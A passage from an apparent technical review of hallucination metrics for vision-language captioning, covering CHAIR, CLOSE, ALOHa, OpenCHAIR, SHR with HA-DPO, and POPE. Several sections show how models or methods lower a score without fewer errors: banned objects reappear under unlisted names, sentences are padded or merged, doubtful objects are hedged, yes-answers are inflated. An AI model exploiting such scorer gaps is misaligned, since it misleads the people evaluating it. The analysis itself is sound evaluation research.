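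The F1 values need a small correction because Wang and Lai calculate precision from CHAIRi, which counts repeated mentions, and models repeat real objects more often than imagined ones. Counting each object once, as in the last two columns, gives LLaVA-1.5 an F1 of 77.0 for the original captions, 82.0 at a refusal rate of 20%, 80.7 at 30% and 76.2 at 40%. A refusal rate of 20% is still best, but 30% now also beats the original.

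The hallucination counts also miss some refused objects, which reappear in the captions as words outside the scorer's list. Most of the remaining errors for Qwen3-VL at 35% are miscounts by the CHAIR program.

Jo and colleagues found a similar turning point with a method that steers attention towards the image. As they increased its strength on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRi fell from 12.8% to about 5%, while F1 stayed in the seventies. Beyond that strength, F1 dropped sharply and the captions became, in their words, "overly short". They recommend a strength just before this drop, but a team choosing by CHAIR alone would pick a higher one.

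### When caution is worth the cost

Caution can still be useful, because an invented object may do a blind reader more harm than a missing one. For visually impaired readers who prefer correct captions to fuller ones, a model improves when it leaves out low-confidence details, even if it is no better at recognizing what is in the image.

How high to set the refusal rate depends on how bad a false object is compared with a missing one, and the CLOSE figures allow a rough calculation. On LLaVA-1.5, raising the rate from zero to 20% removes about seven hallucinated objects for every real one lost, which almost any reader would accept. Raising it from 20% to 30% removes 91 hallucinated objects and 95 real ones, so it makes sense only for a reader who considers an invented object at least as bad as an omission. From 30% to 40%, the captions lose more than two real objects for each hallucination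 removed, and from 40% to 50% they lose nine.

CHAIRs improves at each of these steps. The last step lowers it from 6.6% to 3.6%, but while the 500 captions mention 16 fewer false objects, they also mention 144 fewer true ones.

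## Errors the object list cannot see

The CLOSE results above count only objects on COCO's list of 80 categories. A caption can also mention objects that are neither in the image nor on the list, and CHAIR sometimes counts a correct word as a false object. Both problems get worse when someone tries to lower the CHAIR score.

### What the list leaves out

*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a caption that mentions scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, of which CHAIR checks only the scissors. CHAIR's synonym list hides other errors by mapping both "goose" and "duck" to "bird", so a caption that calls a goose a duck passes. If a model describes a child playing the drums as "a man playing the guitar", CHAIR finds no error, because "man" and "child" both map to "person" and "guitar" is not on the list.

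CHAIR also can't detect errors in attributes, relations or counts, because it checks only object names. Wang and Lai reproduce a caption that reads "the bottles are scattered around the table", although the photograph shows only one bottle. CHAIR counts the mention as correct because the annotations include a bottle.

Much of what a model names can fall outside the list. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examines systems in which a language model names objects and a detector then looks for them in the image. Of the resulting detections, 48.2% had labels outside COCO's 80 categories. In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can improve its CHAIR score by naming objects that COCO does not list.

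### Correct words that count as errors

CHAIR also matches words regardless of their meaning in the sentence. In "an orange cat", it counts the fruit. It reduces "seated" to "seat", which the synonym list maps to "chair", and it reduces "tied" to "tie", the item of clothing. "No dog" counts as a mention of a dog, and a "vessel sink", a bowl-shaped washbasin, counts as a boat. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered "orange" so unreliable that they left it out of the main results in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*.

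Wang and Lai wrote rules to find colour words, verb forms and negations among the hallucinations that CHAIR reports. These miscounts made up 2% of the hallucinations for LLaVA-1.5 (9 of 431), but 24% to 29% for three newer models (51 of 214 for Qwen2.5-VL, 127 of 440 for Qwen3-VL and 140 of 491 for Qwen3.5). The newer models write longer captions and use "orange", "seated" and "tied" more often. CHAIR therefore makes them look worse compared with LLaVA-1.5 than they are.

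### How CLOSE decides what to refuse

CLOSE queries the model about a new object only if it is in the scorer's vocabulary. The prompt contains the image and a question such as "Is there a bowl in this image?", but not the caption so far, because including the caption made the model's answers slightly less accurate. CLOSE then computes a probability p from the model's relative scores for "yes" and "no".

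A second score, s, comes from a small linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the object word. The classifier needs no human labels. It learns from rough labels based on four warning signs:

- The hidden state barely changes when a plain grey picture replaces the photograph.
- The hidden state is unlike those at earlier object mentions.
- The model's state has drifted away from the image content since the caption began.
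- The model was uncertain which word to write.

The system then combines the two scores by rank:

$$r = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

Here R is a score's rank among earlier mentions, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Ranks are necessary because raw probabilities differ so much between models. Refusing 35% of mentions by probability alone would need a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL.

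After a refusal, the system bans every listed spelling of that category. If another problem occurs in the same sentence, the system goes back further, to the start of the noun phrase. At the fifth problem, it ends the sentence early or deletes it.

### Banned objects under other names

The ban blocks certain spellings, but the model may still tend to mention the object. When the system blocked "bowl" in LLaVA-1.5's caption for a photograph of a man in a kitchen, the model wrote "bowel". After the system blocked "microwave", the model wrote "microwaving". Other banned objects appeared misspelled ("banannas"), split in two ("hand bag") or reworded ("cellular device"). Qwen3-VL also wrote blocked objects in Chinese in 83 of its captions for AMBER's 1,004 images.

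Wang and Lai added two defences. After the first refusal in a caption, the system blocks all tokens with characters outside the basic English set. It also checks each new word against a table of variants, synonyms and subtypes, built mainly from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In a test on 400 captions, the table reduced the number that mentioned a refused object under another name from 49 to 5. In other tests, a few such names still got through, including the French "urinoir" for a urinal.

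The table doesn't help when the model replaces one false object with another. Qwen3-VL described a small black appliance on a kitchen counter as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". The system rejected "toaster", then "oven", then "microwave", and the model wrote "blender" instead. The picture contains neither a coffee maker nor a blender, but neither word is on COCO's list, so the official hallucination count fell from one to zero even though the caption was no more accurate.

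The model can make this substitution without any information about CHAIR, and CLOSE does not reward it for a lower score. The system blocks only listed words, so when the model keeps describing the same doubtful part of the picture, it often uses an unlisted word.

### A measured reduction of 100% and a true one of 33%

Wang and Lai tested how common this is by running Qwen3-VL on 500 AMBER images, with and without CLOSE at a refusal rate of 35%. They then used two separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to check whether each noun in the captions named something present in the image, without labels showing which system had produced each caption. An object counted as false only if both runs marked it absent, and as real only if both marked it present.

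| | False objects on AMBER's list | False objects off the list | All false objects | All real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 159 | 153 | 312 | 5,750 |
| With CLOSE | 0 | 210 | 210 | 4,940 |

CLOSE reduced the total number of false objects in the captions by 33%, from 312 to 210, but anyone who checked only listed objects would conclude that it had eliminated hallucination. The captions lost 159 listed false objects and gained 57 unlisted ones, which offset more than a third of that reduction. The increase of 57 has a 95% interval of 29 to 85, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

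AMBER's official script gives a similarly flattering result. On 744 images, including these 500, it counted 715 hallucinations before the intervention and 64 after, a fall of 91%.

Even the 33% drop in false objects partly reflects more cautious captions, which also named 14% fewer real objects. Among the objects that the judge model could settle, the share that were false fell from 5.1% to 4.1%, a much smaller improvement than either list-based count suggests. The exact numbers depend on the judge model, and no person checked them. The two runs agreed on 96% of the nouns for which both gave a clear verdict.

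A smaller test suggests that raising the refusal rate too far can make the captions worse while the score continues to improve. On 100 AMBER images, LLaVA-1.5's original captions contained 57 listed and 18 unlisted false objects, 75 in all. At a refusal rate of 30%, they contained 4 listed and 25 unlisted, 29 in all. Raising the rate to 40% cut the listed false objects to 3, but the unlisted ones rose to 33 and the total to 36. The captions also mentioned 23 fewer real objects. With so few images and only one judgment per noun, the rise from 29 to 36 could be due to chance.

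### What remains after strong optimisation

On COCO, the official count of hallucinations for Qwen3-VL fell from 440 to 137 at a refusal rate of 35%. Colour words, verb forms and negations accounted for 127 of the original 440 and 123 of the remaining 137, so their share rose from 29% to 90%.

Any method that leaves such miscounts alone will have this effect. Let E be the number of miscounts and T the number of other flagged mentions. If a method removes a fraction x of T, miscounts make up this share of what remains:

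$$\frac{E}{E+(1-x)\,T}$$

As a method removes more of the mentions it can reach, measurement error makes up a larger share of its score. With E at 127 and T at 313, that share is 29% at the start, 45% after the method has removed half of T, and 91% after it has removed 96% of T.

Claude Opus 5.5 also checked the other flagged mentions against the images, again in two runs. Together with the miscounts, those judgments show what the official figures contained.

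| What CHAIR had flagged | Original | With CLOSE at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Colour word, verb form, negation or similar | 127 | 123 |
| Noun with another meaning, as in "vessel sink" | 114 | 1 |
| Object that is in the image | 33 | 9 |
| Borderline case for the category | 41 | 1 |
| Object absent according to both runs | 58 | 0 |
| Object absent according to one run only | 41 | 2 |
| Other disagreement, or unclear | 26 | 1 |
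| Total | 440 | 137 |

Only 58 of the original 440 hallucinations (13%) were confirmed by both runs. The runs disagreed on 18% of the items they checked, so the exact split is uncertain, but counting every object that either run found absent still gives only 99.

Much of the improvement in the score was also spurious. Of the 303 flags that disappeared, 113 were nouns that CHAIR had misread and 58 were confirmed false objects. The misread nouns disappeared because CLOSE uses the same word list as CHAIR. When Qwen3-VL writes "vessel sink", CLOSE checks whether there is a boat in the image. The model correctly answers no, so CLOSE deletes a correct phrase.

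On COCO, the official score also understates how well CLOSE did with listed objects. CHAIRs fell from 57.8% to 24.4%, which suggests that nearly a quarter of the captions still contain an invented object, but the share of images with a confirmed false object from the list fell from 10.8% to zero. The judge model did not check unlisted words on this test, so the result doesn't show whether they replaced the false objects, as they did on AMBER.

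Measurement error also makes good methods hard to compare. When CLOSE used only the direct question, without the hidden-state classifier, it left 143 hallucinations by the official count, only 4% more than the full system's 137. After removing the miscounts, the figures are 21 and 14, so the full system left a third fewer. A useless change could easily improve the official score more. For example, banning the word "orange" would cut the full system's count roughly in half without correcting any errors, because 70 of the 137 were uses of the word as a colour.

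### Objects missing from the annotations

Some of CHAIR's false alarms come from gaps in the annotations. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 5,000 COCO validation images for the same 80 categories. Annotators marked every possible object over three rounds, adding what earlier rounds had missed. Others drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of annotated objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487.

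The 40% overstates how much the original annotators overlooked, because the new count also includes objects in areas that COCO had labelled only as groups. Experts who reviewed 600 images estimated that the original annotations missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones 6.1%. Comparing the two sets of annotations found 16,219 missing objects, but most were small or had uncertain labels, and only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels tall and had a label with at least 80% support.

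The effect on CHAIR is even smaller. CHAIR depends only on whether a category appears in the image, so the score doesn't change if the annotators missed the tenth person in a crowd. Captions written by people also fill some gaps in the annotations, and current evaluations such as *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still combine the two sources. Of the 440 official hallucinations in Qwen3-VL's original captions, 33 were objects that were in the picture.

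These gaps still matter when CHAIR serves as a training reward. Since the missing objects are mostly small, the reward would especially discourage correct mentions of small objects. More detailed captions are also more likely to name something the annotators left out.

### ALOHa

A scorer can avoid the fixed list by using a language model to find the objects in a caption. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, had ChatGPT extract the visible objects from a model's caption and from captions written by people. They added objects found by a detector to the reference list. A text model then turns each object phrase into numbers, so that the similarity of two phrases can be calculated, and an algorithm pairs each object in the caption with a different reference object so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If m(c) is the reference object paired with c, the caption's score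 is that of its worst match:

$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_c\ \text{similarity}(c, m(c))$$

Petryk and colleagues tested how often each scorer could point to a hallucinated object in captions known to contain a hallucination.

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT: captions of COCO images, with errors marked by experts | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| nocaps-FOIL: one object swapped, many objects outside COCO's list | 14.4% | 45.2% |
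| FOIL: one COCO object swapped for another | 79.0% | 40.0% |

ALOHa does much better than CHAIR on the first two sets. But on FOIL, where every false object is on COCO's list, CHAIR is almost twice as accurate as ALOHa. ALOHa's 20.3% on HAT is still low, partly because the set includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither scorer is designed to find.

ALOHa creates new ways to improve a score without improving the caption. It does not penalise objects that a caption marks as uncertain. This is reasonable when the uncertainty is real, but a model trained on ALOHa could learn to put "possibly" before every doubtful object. Qwen3-VL's "possibly a coffee maker or blender" would probably escape any penalty. The score also depends only on the worst match, so once a caption contains one badly matched object, adding others that match no worse does not lower the score.

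ALOHa's pairing step also has problems. Wysoczańska and colleagues note that if a caption names more objects than the reference list contains, ALOHa ignores the unpaired ones. If the list is incomplete, it can pair unrelated objects, as when it matched "sunglasses" with "cell phone". They also found that it favours shorter captions. Similar objects cause errors too. In one of Petryk and colleagues' own examples, an invented electric guitar scored well because the reference contained an acoustic one.

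Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that ALOHa needs good reference captions, and that its scores may change when the company behind the language model updates or withdraws the model.

### OpenCHAIR

OpenCHAIR, from Ben-Kish and colleagues, covers a wider range of objects by generating the images. A language model writes captions in COCO's style about less common things, and an image generator makes an image for each. Manual filtering removed 3% of the pairs, leaving about 5,000 images and 2,400 types of object. To score a new caption, a program extracts its concrete nouns. A language model then takes the original caption and outputs whether an image with that caption contains each object. The score is the share of objects for which the output is no.

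The benchmark can expose methods that work only on listed objects. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested TLC-A, a decoding method that chooses between candidate captions based on the model's confidence in COCO object words. They had set its confidence threshold using its CHAIR results.

| Model | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 2.3% → 1.9% | 3.5% → 2.8% | 19.2% → 19.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 1.7% → 1.3% | 2.6% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 17.0% |

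TLC-A reduced both CHAIR scores by about a fifth and left OpenCHAIR unchanged. Unlike CLOSE on AMBER, it shows no sign of replacing listed errors with unlisted ones. MOCHa, a training method from the same group, uses no object list. It lowered both kinds of score, although OpenCHAIR fell by less than one point on these two models.

OpenCHAIR catches nearly every hallucination but raises many false alarms. For each benchmark, Ben-Kish and colleagues checked 428 object mentions from each of four models by hand. Across the OpenCHAIR samples, the scorer flagged 197 of 199 hallucinated objects, but also 167 objects that were in the pictures. Nearly half of its flags were wrong, and its hallucination rate of 21% was almost twice the true rate of 12%. CHAIR caught only 31 of 45 hallucinations in its samples, with 8 false alarms.

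The main comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of a scorer's accuracy on real objects and its accuracy on hallucinated ones. Across the four models, OpenCHAIR scored between 0.93 and 0.95, and CHAIR scored between 0.77 and 0.90. Balanced accuracy gives the few hallucinated objects as much weight as the many real ones, so the false alarms hardly affect it.

The false alarms arise because the images are generated from short captions, which cannot describe everything in the resulting picture. If the generator adds a cup to a table, OpenCHAIR counts a model's mention of the cup as an error. Optimising for OpenCHAIR would therefore favour captions that name only the main objects, much as CHAIRs does. The benchmark also uses synthetic images and checks only objects.

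OVFact uses no reference captions. A language model lists the objects in a caption, and image-recognition tools look for each one in the picture. The score combines the share they find with a measure of coverage, which counters the incentive to say less. But a real object that the tools miss still counts against the caption, so a model trained on this score could learn to leave out the objects they tend to miss.

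### A longer list for CLOSE

Wang and Lai also tried to stop the substitution by extending CLOSE's checks to 21,451 WordNet words for concrete things. On the same 500 AMBER images, again at a refusal rate of 35%, the total number of false objects fell from 312 to 9. The number of false objects missing from AMBER's list fell to 7, compared with 210 when the system checked only that list.

With the longer list, the number of real objects fell 24%, from 5,750 to 4,346, compared with 14% for the shorter list. But the longer list removed only about five real objects for each false one, while the shorter list removed about eight, because many of the false objects it removed were replaced by false objects that were not on the list. On 100 images from another collection, false objects fell from 77 to 3, and real ones again fell by 24%.

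A lower refusal rate gives a better tradeoff between removing false objects and keeping real ones. On 100 AMBER images that Wang and Lai had also used for development, a rate of 20% with the longer list cut false objects from 85 to 18 and real ones by 10%. The system still checks only whether an object is present, so a caption that describes several bottles scattered around a table would pass even if the table had only one bottle on it.

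## Sentence-level judging and SHR

A judge model that checks whole sentences can catch errors that an object list misses, such as a caption that turns one bottle into several or gets a colour, action or position wrong. These errors can increase even as invented objects decrease. In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) had three people check descriptions of 100 COCO images and found that ordinary DPO training made LLaVA-1.5 invent fewer objects but make more errors of nearly every other kind.

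*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the sentence-level hallucination ratio, or SHR, which was meant to cover all of these errors. It also introduced HA-DPO, a training method intended to lower SHR.

### How SHR works

The test uses 200 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 images in which annotators marked regions and described each one in a few words. The model under test writes a detailed description of each photograph. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then marks each sentence of that description as correct, as a hallucination or, for subjective matters such as mood, as impossible to judge. GPT-4 receives the annotators' region descriptions, such as "woman holding a white bag", the position of each region, and some facts about each image that Zhao and colleagues added by hand, but not the image itself.

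If the description of image i has s_i sentences, of which GPT-4 marks h_i as hallucinations, the score over N images is

$$\text{SHR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}$$

A sentence that GPT-4 cannot judge still counts in the total, so it lowers the score just as a correct sentence does.

In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a city street in four sentences. The first and last mention bicycles, which are not in the annotations, and GPT-4 marks both sentences as hallucinations. The SHR is 50%, largely because the model mentioned one kind of object twice.

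In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, SHR instead stands for Structured Hallucination Rate, a score computed by splitting an answer into separate claims and giving each a severity between 0 and 1. This score cannot be compared with the sentence-level SHR.

### Training on the judge's corrections

HA-DPO gets its training data from the same judge and the same kind of annotations. Zhao and colleagues built preference pairs from 2,000 other Visual Genome images in three steps.

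1. The model describes an image.
2. GPT-4 compares the description with the annotations, marks the false sentences and writes a corrected version.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the original and the corrected version three times each, so that both are in its own style.

This produced 6,000 good and 6,000 bad descriptions. Turning descriptions into questions and answers brought the total to about 16,000 pairs. The model then trains with the DPO loss described earlier, with the corrected answer as the winner. Without the third step, the model could lower its loss by imitating GPT-4's style without becoming more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues left that step out, the model eventually kept repeating the same word or sentence.

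The paper shows these steps for one photograph of skiers. The original description has six sentences, and GPT-4 marks three as hallucinations. It rejects two of these because they mention trees, the sky and clouds, which are missing from the region descriptions but could still be in the photograph. In the corrected version, the sentence about the sky becomes "The skiers are equipped with helmets, goggles and ski poles", which largely repeats an earlier sentence. After the rewriting step, the good answers have two or three sentences and the bad ones five or six. Training on pairs like this one would teach a model to avoid errors, but also to write less and to leave out whatever annotators tend not to mention.

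SHR fell only slightly, from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, an early open chat model, from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5. At four or five sentences per description, 200 images yield 800 to 1,000 sentences, so the difference between two SHR scores has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points if the sentences are independent. Any one of these reductions could therefore be due to chance, although the improvement in all three models is encouraging. The same training had a much larger effect on short answers, raising MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's easiest set of yes/no questions from 51% to 86%.

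### Lowering the ratio without removing an error

Suppose a model describes the photograph of the woman with the phone in five sentences: "A woman talks on a cell phone. She has a handbag. A car is behind her. She is sitting on a bench. A dog lies at her feet." The photograph shows no bench or dog, so two of the five sentences are wrong and the SHR is 40%.

If the model adds five sentences that are trivially true, such as "The phone is close to her head", the SHR falls to two in ten, or 20%. The reader still gets both errors and has more to read. In general, adding k true sentences to a description with h false ones among s changes the ratio to

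$$\frac{h}{s+k}$$

so doubling the length with safe statements always halves the score.

The model could also merge its two errors: "She is sitting on a bench with a dog at her feet." The description now has four sentences, one of them false, so its SHR is 25%. Deleting the dog would also give 25%. SHR is therefore the same whether the model corrects an error or moves it into another false sentence. Merging and padding together lower the score to one in nine, or 11%.

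Unlike CHAIRs, SHR does not automatically fall when a description gets shorter. If the model drops the sentence about the car, SHR rises to 50%. But errors tend to come late in a description, as they do here, so a model that stopped after its third sentence would have an SHR of zero.

### How pooling favours long answers

SHR adds up the sentences for all 200 images before dividing, which is the same as averaging the images' own ratios with each image weighted by its number of sentences:

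$$\text{SHR} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j} \cdot \frac{h_i}{s_i}$$

Suppose a model describes two photographs. It writes four sentences about a confusing one, three of them false, and sixteen about a simple one, one of them false. The pooled SHR is 4 in 20, or 20%. The plain average of the two ratios, 75% and 6.25%, is about 41%. The two methods would agree if the model had written the same number of sentences for both photographs.

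Pooling also makes padding easier. A model can lower its SHR by writing more about simple photographs that it already describes without error, even if its descriptions of difficult ones don't change. With a plain average, padding lowers the score only in descriptions that contain errors. The drawback of a plain average is that a one-sentence answer counts as much as one with sixteen.

### A judge that reads annotations

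GPT-4's verdicts depend on what the annotators wrote down. Visual Genome's annotations are detailed compared with those of other image collections, with an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships per image. But like COCO's, they have gaps, and GPT-4 can count a true detail as a hallucination if the annotators left it out.

Zhao and colleagues measured this by checking GPT-4's verdicts by hand on about 250 sentences that three models had written about 20 images. With the region descriptions alone, GPT-4 was right 88.3% of the time and rejected about 12% of the correct sentences. At that rate, a model that made no mistakes would have an SHR of about 12%. Adding the hand-written facts raised GPT-4's accuracy to 95.8% and cut the share of correct sentences it rejected to between 2% and 3%. With them, GPT-4 also found more of the hallucinated sentences, though it still missed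 about 8%.

The accuracy of 95.8% may not carry over to newer models. Zhao and colleagues added the facts after seeing GPT-4's mistakes, and they tested them on descriptions by three models from 2023. If a model describes details that neither the annotations nor the added facts cover, some of its true sentences will be counted as hallucinations.

GPT-4 also makes the opposite error, accepting vague sentences. In the ski example, it accepted the statement that the mood is "one of excitement and adventure", since nothing in the annotations could contradict it. In the street example, it accepted a sentence about a woman in a white dress who seems to be crossing the street. It cited the annotations' mention of a woman walking and other people, which supports neither the dress nor the crossing. Chen and Li argue more generally that a judge without access to the image can be misled by wording that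 is plausible but wrong.

Both kinds of error favor vague sentences over specific ones. The judge will nearly always accept a sentence about a lively atmosphere, but it may well reject one about a small cloud in the corner even when the cloud is there. HA-DPO uses the same judge to choose its training answers, so a model could learn this preference in training and then score well on the test because of it. The same problem arises on a larger scale when judge models serve directly as training rewards.

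Using human raters would not remove every loophole. In their study, Chen and Li told raters not to count openly uncertain statements, such as "there might be", as hallucinations unless they contained a concrete error. A captioning model could therefore still avoid penalties by hedging constantly, as it can with ALOHa.

### Agreement with human raters

*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) compares GPT-4 with two human experts as judges of hallucination in descriptions of unaltered images. For MiniGPT-4, the experts found hallucinations in 49.3% of sentences and GPT-4 in 54.4%. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 42.4% and 45.2%. GPT-4 flagged somewhat more sentences than the experts did, as expected of a judge that treats missing annotations as evidence of error, but it ranked the two models in the same order.

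GPT-4's hallucination rate was 5.1 points higher than the experts' for one model and 2.7 points higher for the other. Equal strictness would not have affected the comparison, but this uneven strictness widened the gap between the models from 6.9 points to 9.3. The 2.4-point difference is about as large as HA-DPO's improvements. Similar overall rates also don't prove that GPT-4 and the experts flagged the same sentences.

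### Adding sentence and word counts

Huang, Dong and colleagues reported more than the ratio when they tested OPERA, a decoding intervention that steers the model away from relying too heavily on a few earlier words. Their paper, *OPERA* (2023), gives six measures for each set of descriptions:

- sentences per image and words per image
- hallucinated sentences per image and hallucinated words per image
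- the ratio of hallucinated sentences and the ratio of hallucinated words

They describe the ratios as averages over images, so their sentence ratio is not quite the pooled SHR. They also give GPT-4 stricter instructions, asking it to watch especially for claims about things the region descriptions do not mention.

The table applies these measures to the example of the woman with the phone. For simplicity, each original or added sentence counts as eight words, the merged sentence counts as sixteen, and every word in a false sentence counts as hallucinated.

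| Description | Sentences | False sentences | Sentence ratio | Words | False words | Word ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Five true sentences added | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Two false sentences merged | 4 | 1 | 25% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| One false sentence deleted | 4 | 1 | 25% | 32 | 8 | 25% |

Both tricks show up in the counts, because the caption still has two false sentences after padding and sixteen false words after merging. Only the real correction lowers every measure of error.

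But this works only for a reader who looks at the counts. Huang and colleagues plot the six measures on a radar chart, where a larger area means a better result, and they treat more sentences and more words as better because these suggest a more detailed description. On such a chart, padding improves four of the six measures and worsens none. A later thesis, *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (Huo, 2025), uses a similar chart to compare decoding methods by SHR, sentences per image, words per image and fluency. Zhao and colleagues measure fluency as the share of words or short phrases that are distinct. This offers some protection against padding because the score falls when a model repeats itself, but it would not catch padding with varied but empty sentences.

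Like CHAIR, the six measures also leave out coverage.

### Repetition and filler in real captions

A model could lower its SHR by padding its answers, but none of these studies shows a model doing so deliberately. The HA-DPO results give little sign of it. When Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the training constraint, the model with the most repetitive text had the highest SHR, 57.2%, while the best setting had less repetition and an SHR of 51.4%.

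Some methods produce repetition as a side effect. *AdaIAT* (Zhong, He et al., 2026) examined PAI, which produced the repeated sentence about scissors, and HGAI. Both increase a model's attention to the image, which leaves less for the text it has already written, so the model tends to describe the most prominent object again and again. The paper measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. On a set of 400 images, it fell from 0.61 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 to 0.50 with PAI and 0.49 with HGAI. This measure also falls when a text gets longer, but the paper's examples show nearly identical sentences in a row.

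Their own method, AdaIAT, strengthens attention to the generated text instead and kept variety at 0.61. On the 200 Visual Genome images, HGAI had slightly lower ratios of hallucinated sentences and words, but AdaIAT had fewer of both per image. HGAI must therefore have written more sentences per image. The extra sentences probably lowered its ratios, and some of them were probably repeats.

Of these cases, this one most resembles the padding in the example, but the improvement was real. On COCO, HGAI cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 49.0% to 31.4% while F1 rose from 77.9 to 78.3. The captions had fewer invented objects but were also more repetitive, and a sentence ratio combines both effects in one number.

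Filler can also replace an error. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of a surfer. With ordinary decoding, it mentions other people in the water, who are apparently invented. With OPERA, it writes that the ocean is "filled with waves" and that the waves vary in size and shape. Both descriptions have five sentences. Removing the invented people improves the description, but the new sentences tell the reader almost nothing, and each counts as much in SHR as a sentence about something important.

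### Newer judges

Text-only judging is still in use. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) includes a template for checking descriptions against Visual Genome's region text. Unlike SHR, the template requires a severity score for each false claim about an object, attribute or relationship, which would distinguish a wrong shade of blue from an invented person.

*SAVAA* (2026) instead gives the image to the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and asks it to mark individual words. SHR's judge tends to reject whatever the annotations don't support, while SAVAA's judge should reject an object only if the image provides strong evidence that it is absent. This protects true details that are missing from the annotations, but also invented ones that the judge cannot rule out, such as an object in a dark corner.

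A third approach keeps written annotations but counts facts instead of sentences. For the GIFT benchmark, *PLANE* (2026) describes 206 images with 2,120 hand-written facts about objects, attributes and relations. A program breaks each caption into facts of the same form, and a judge model trained for this task compares them with the hand-written ones. Merging two false claims into one sentence no longer improves the score, because they still count as two facts. A separate cover rate measures how much detail the caption includes. Trivially true facts could still dilute the errors. The annotations also average only about ten facts per image, so a detailed caption will mention many true things that they lack.

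## Yes/no object questions and what they miss about captions

CHAIR, SHR and the newer scores grade free-form text, so a program or a judge model must first identify the claims in the text. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids this step by giving the model an image and a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?" A program then checks whether the answer is yes or no.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE partly because CHAIR scores depend so much on the wording of the request. A yes/no question should leave less room for such variation.

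### How POPE works

The standard test uses 500 COCO images with six questions each. Three questions name objects that the annotators marked in the image. The other three name objects from COCO's 80 categories that the annotators did not mark. POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose these absent objects:

- Random: any absent objects.
- Popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole image collection.
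- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image. If a desk has a keyboard and a mouse on it but no laptop, "laptop" is a likely choice.

Each version has 1,500 questions whose answer is yes and 1,500 whose answer is no, and all three share the same yes questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended POPE that adds two image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, and has 27,000 questions in total.

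Suppose a test has N present and N absent objects. Let TP be the number of correct yes-answers and FP the number of false ones, where the model says yes to an absent object. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + (N - FP)}{2N} \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + N}$$

Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main score and also reported the share of yes-answers. That share matters because a model that always says yes has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 66.7%. Among early models, Multimodal-GPT answered yes to every popular and adversarial question, and the original LLaVA answered yes to between 95% and 99% of questions, depending on the version. LLaVA's tendency to say yes weakens the evidence for POPE's stability. Li and colleagues found that its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, but a model that says yes to nearly everything would score about 67% with any wording.

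### More yes-answers with the same perception

A model can gain accuracy on POPE just by saying yes more readily. Suppose, for example, that a hypothetical model is very confident, fairly confident or doubtful that each object is in the image. Of 100 present objects, it is very confident about 75, fairly confident about 15 and doubtful about 10. For 100 absent objects that are easy to rule out, the numbers are 3, 7 and 90. For 100 absent objects that would fit the scene, they are 15, 25 and 60. The table compares a strict rule, where the model says yes only when very confident, with a lenient one, where it also says yes when fairly confident.

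| Absent objects | Rule | Correct yes | False yes | Share of yes-answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strict | 75 | 3 | 39% | 86% |
| Easy | Lenient | 90 | 10 | 50% | 90% |
| Hard | Strict | 75 | 15 | 45% | 80% |
| Hard | Lenient | 90 | 40 | 65% | 75% |

The lenient rule raises accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones, although the model's perception does not change. In general, extra yes-answers raise accuracy if more than half of them are right.

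By the formula above, extra yes-answers raise F1, the main POPE score, if the share of them that is right exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 80%, that threshold is only 40%, so a model can improve its score by adding yes-answers that are mostly wrong.

### Contrastive decoding and the push towards yes

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued that this is how a popular family of hallucination remedies had earned its POPE results. Contrastive decoding, as described earlier, compares a normal run of the model with a disturbed one, which is meant to bring out its hallucinations. Each run gives every possible next word w a raw score, z(w) in the normal run and z′(w) in the disturbed one. The method then combines them:

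$$z_{\text{CD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w) - \alpha\,z'(w)$$

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. VCD disturbs the model by adding noise to the image, ICD by adding a misleading instruction, and SID by keeping only the parts of the image that received the least attention.

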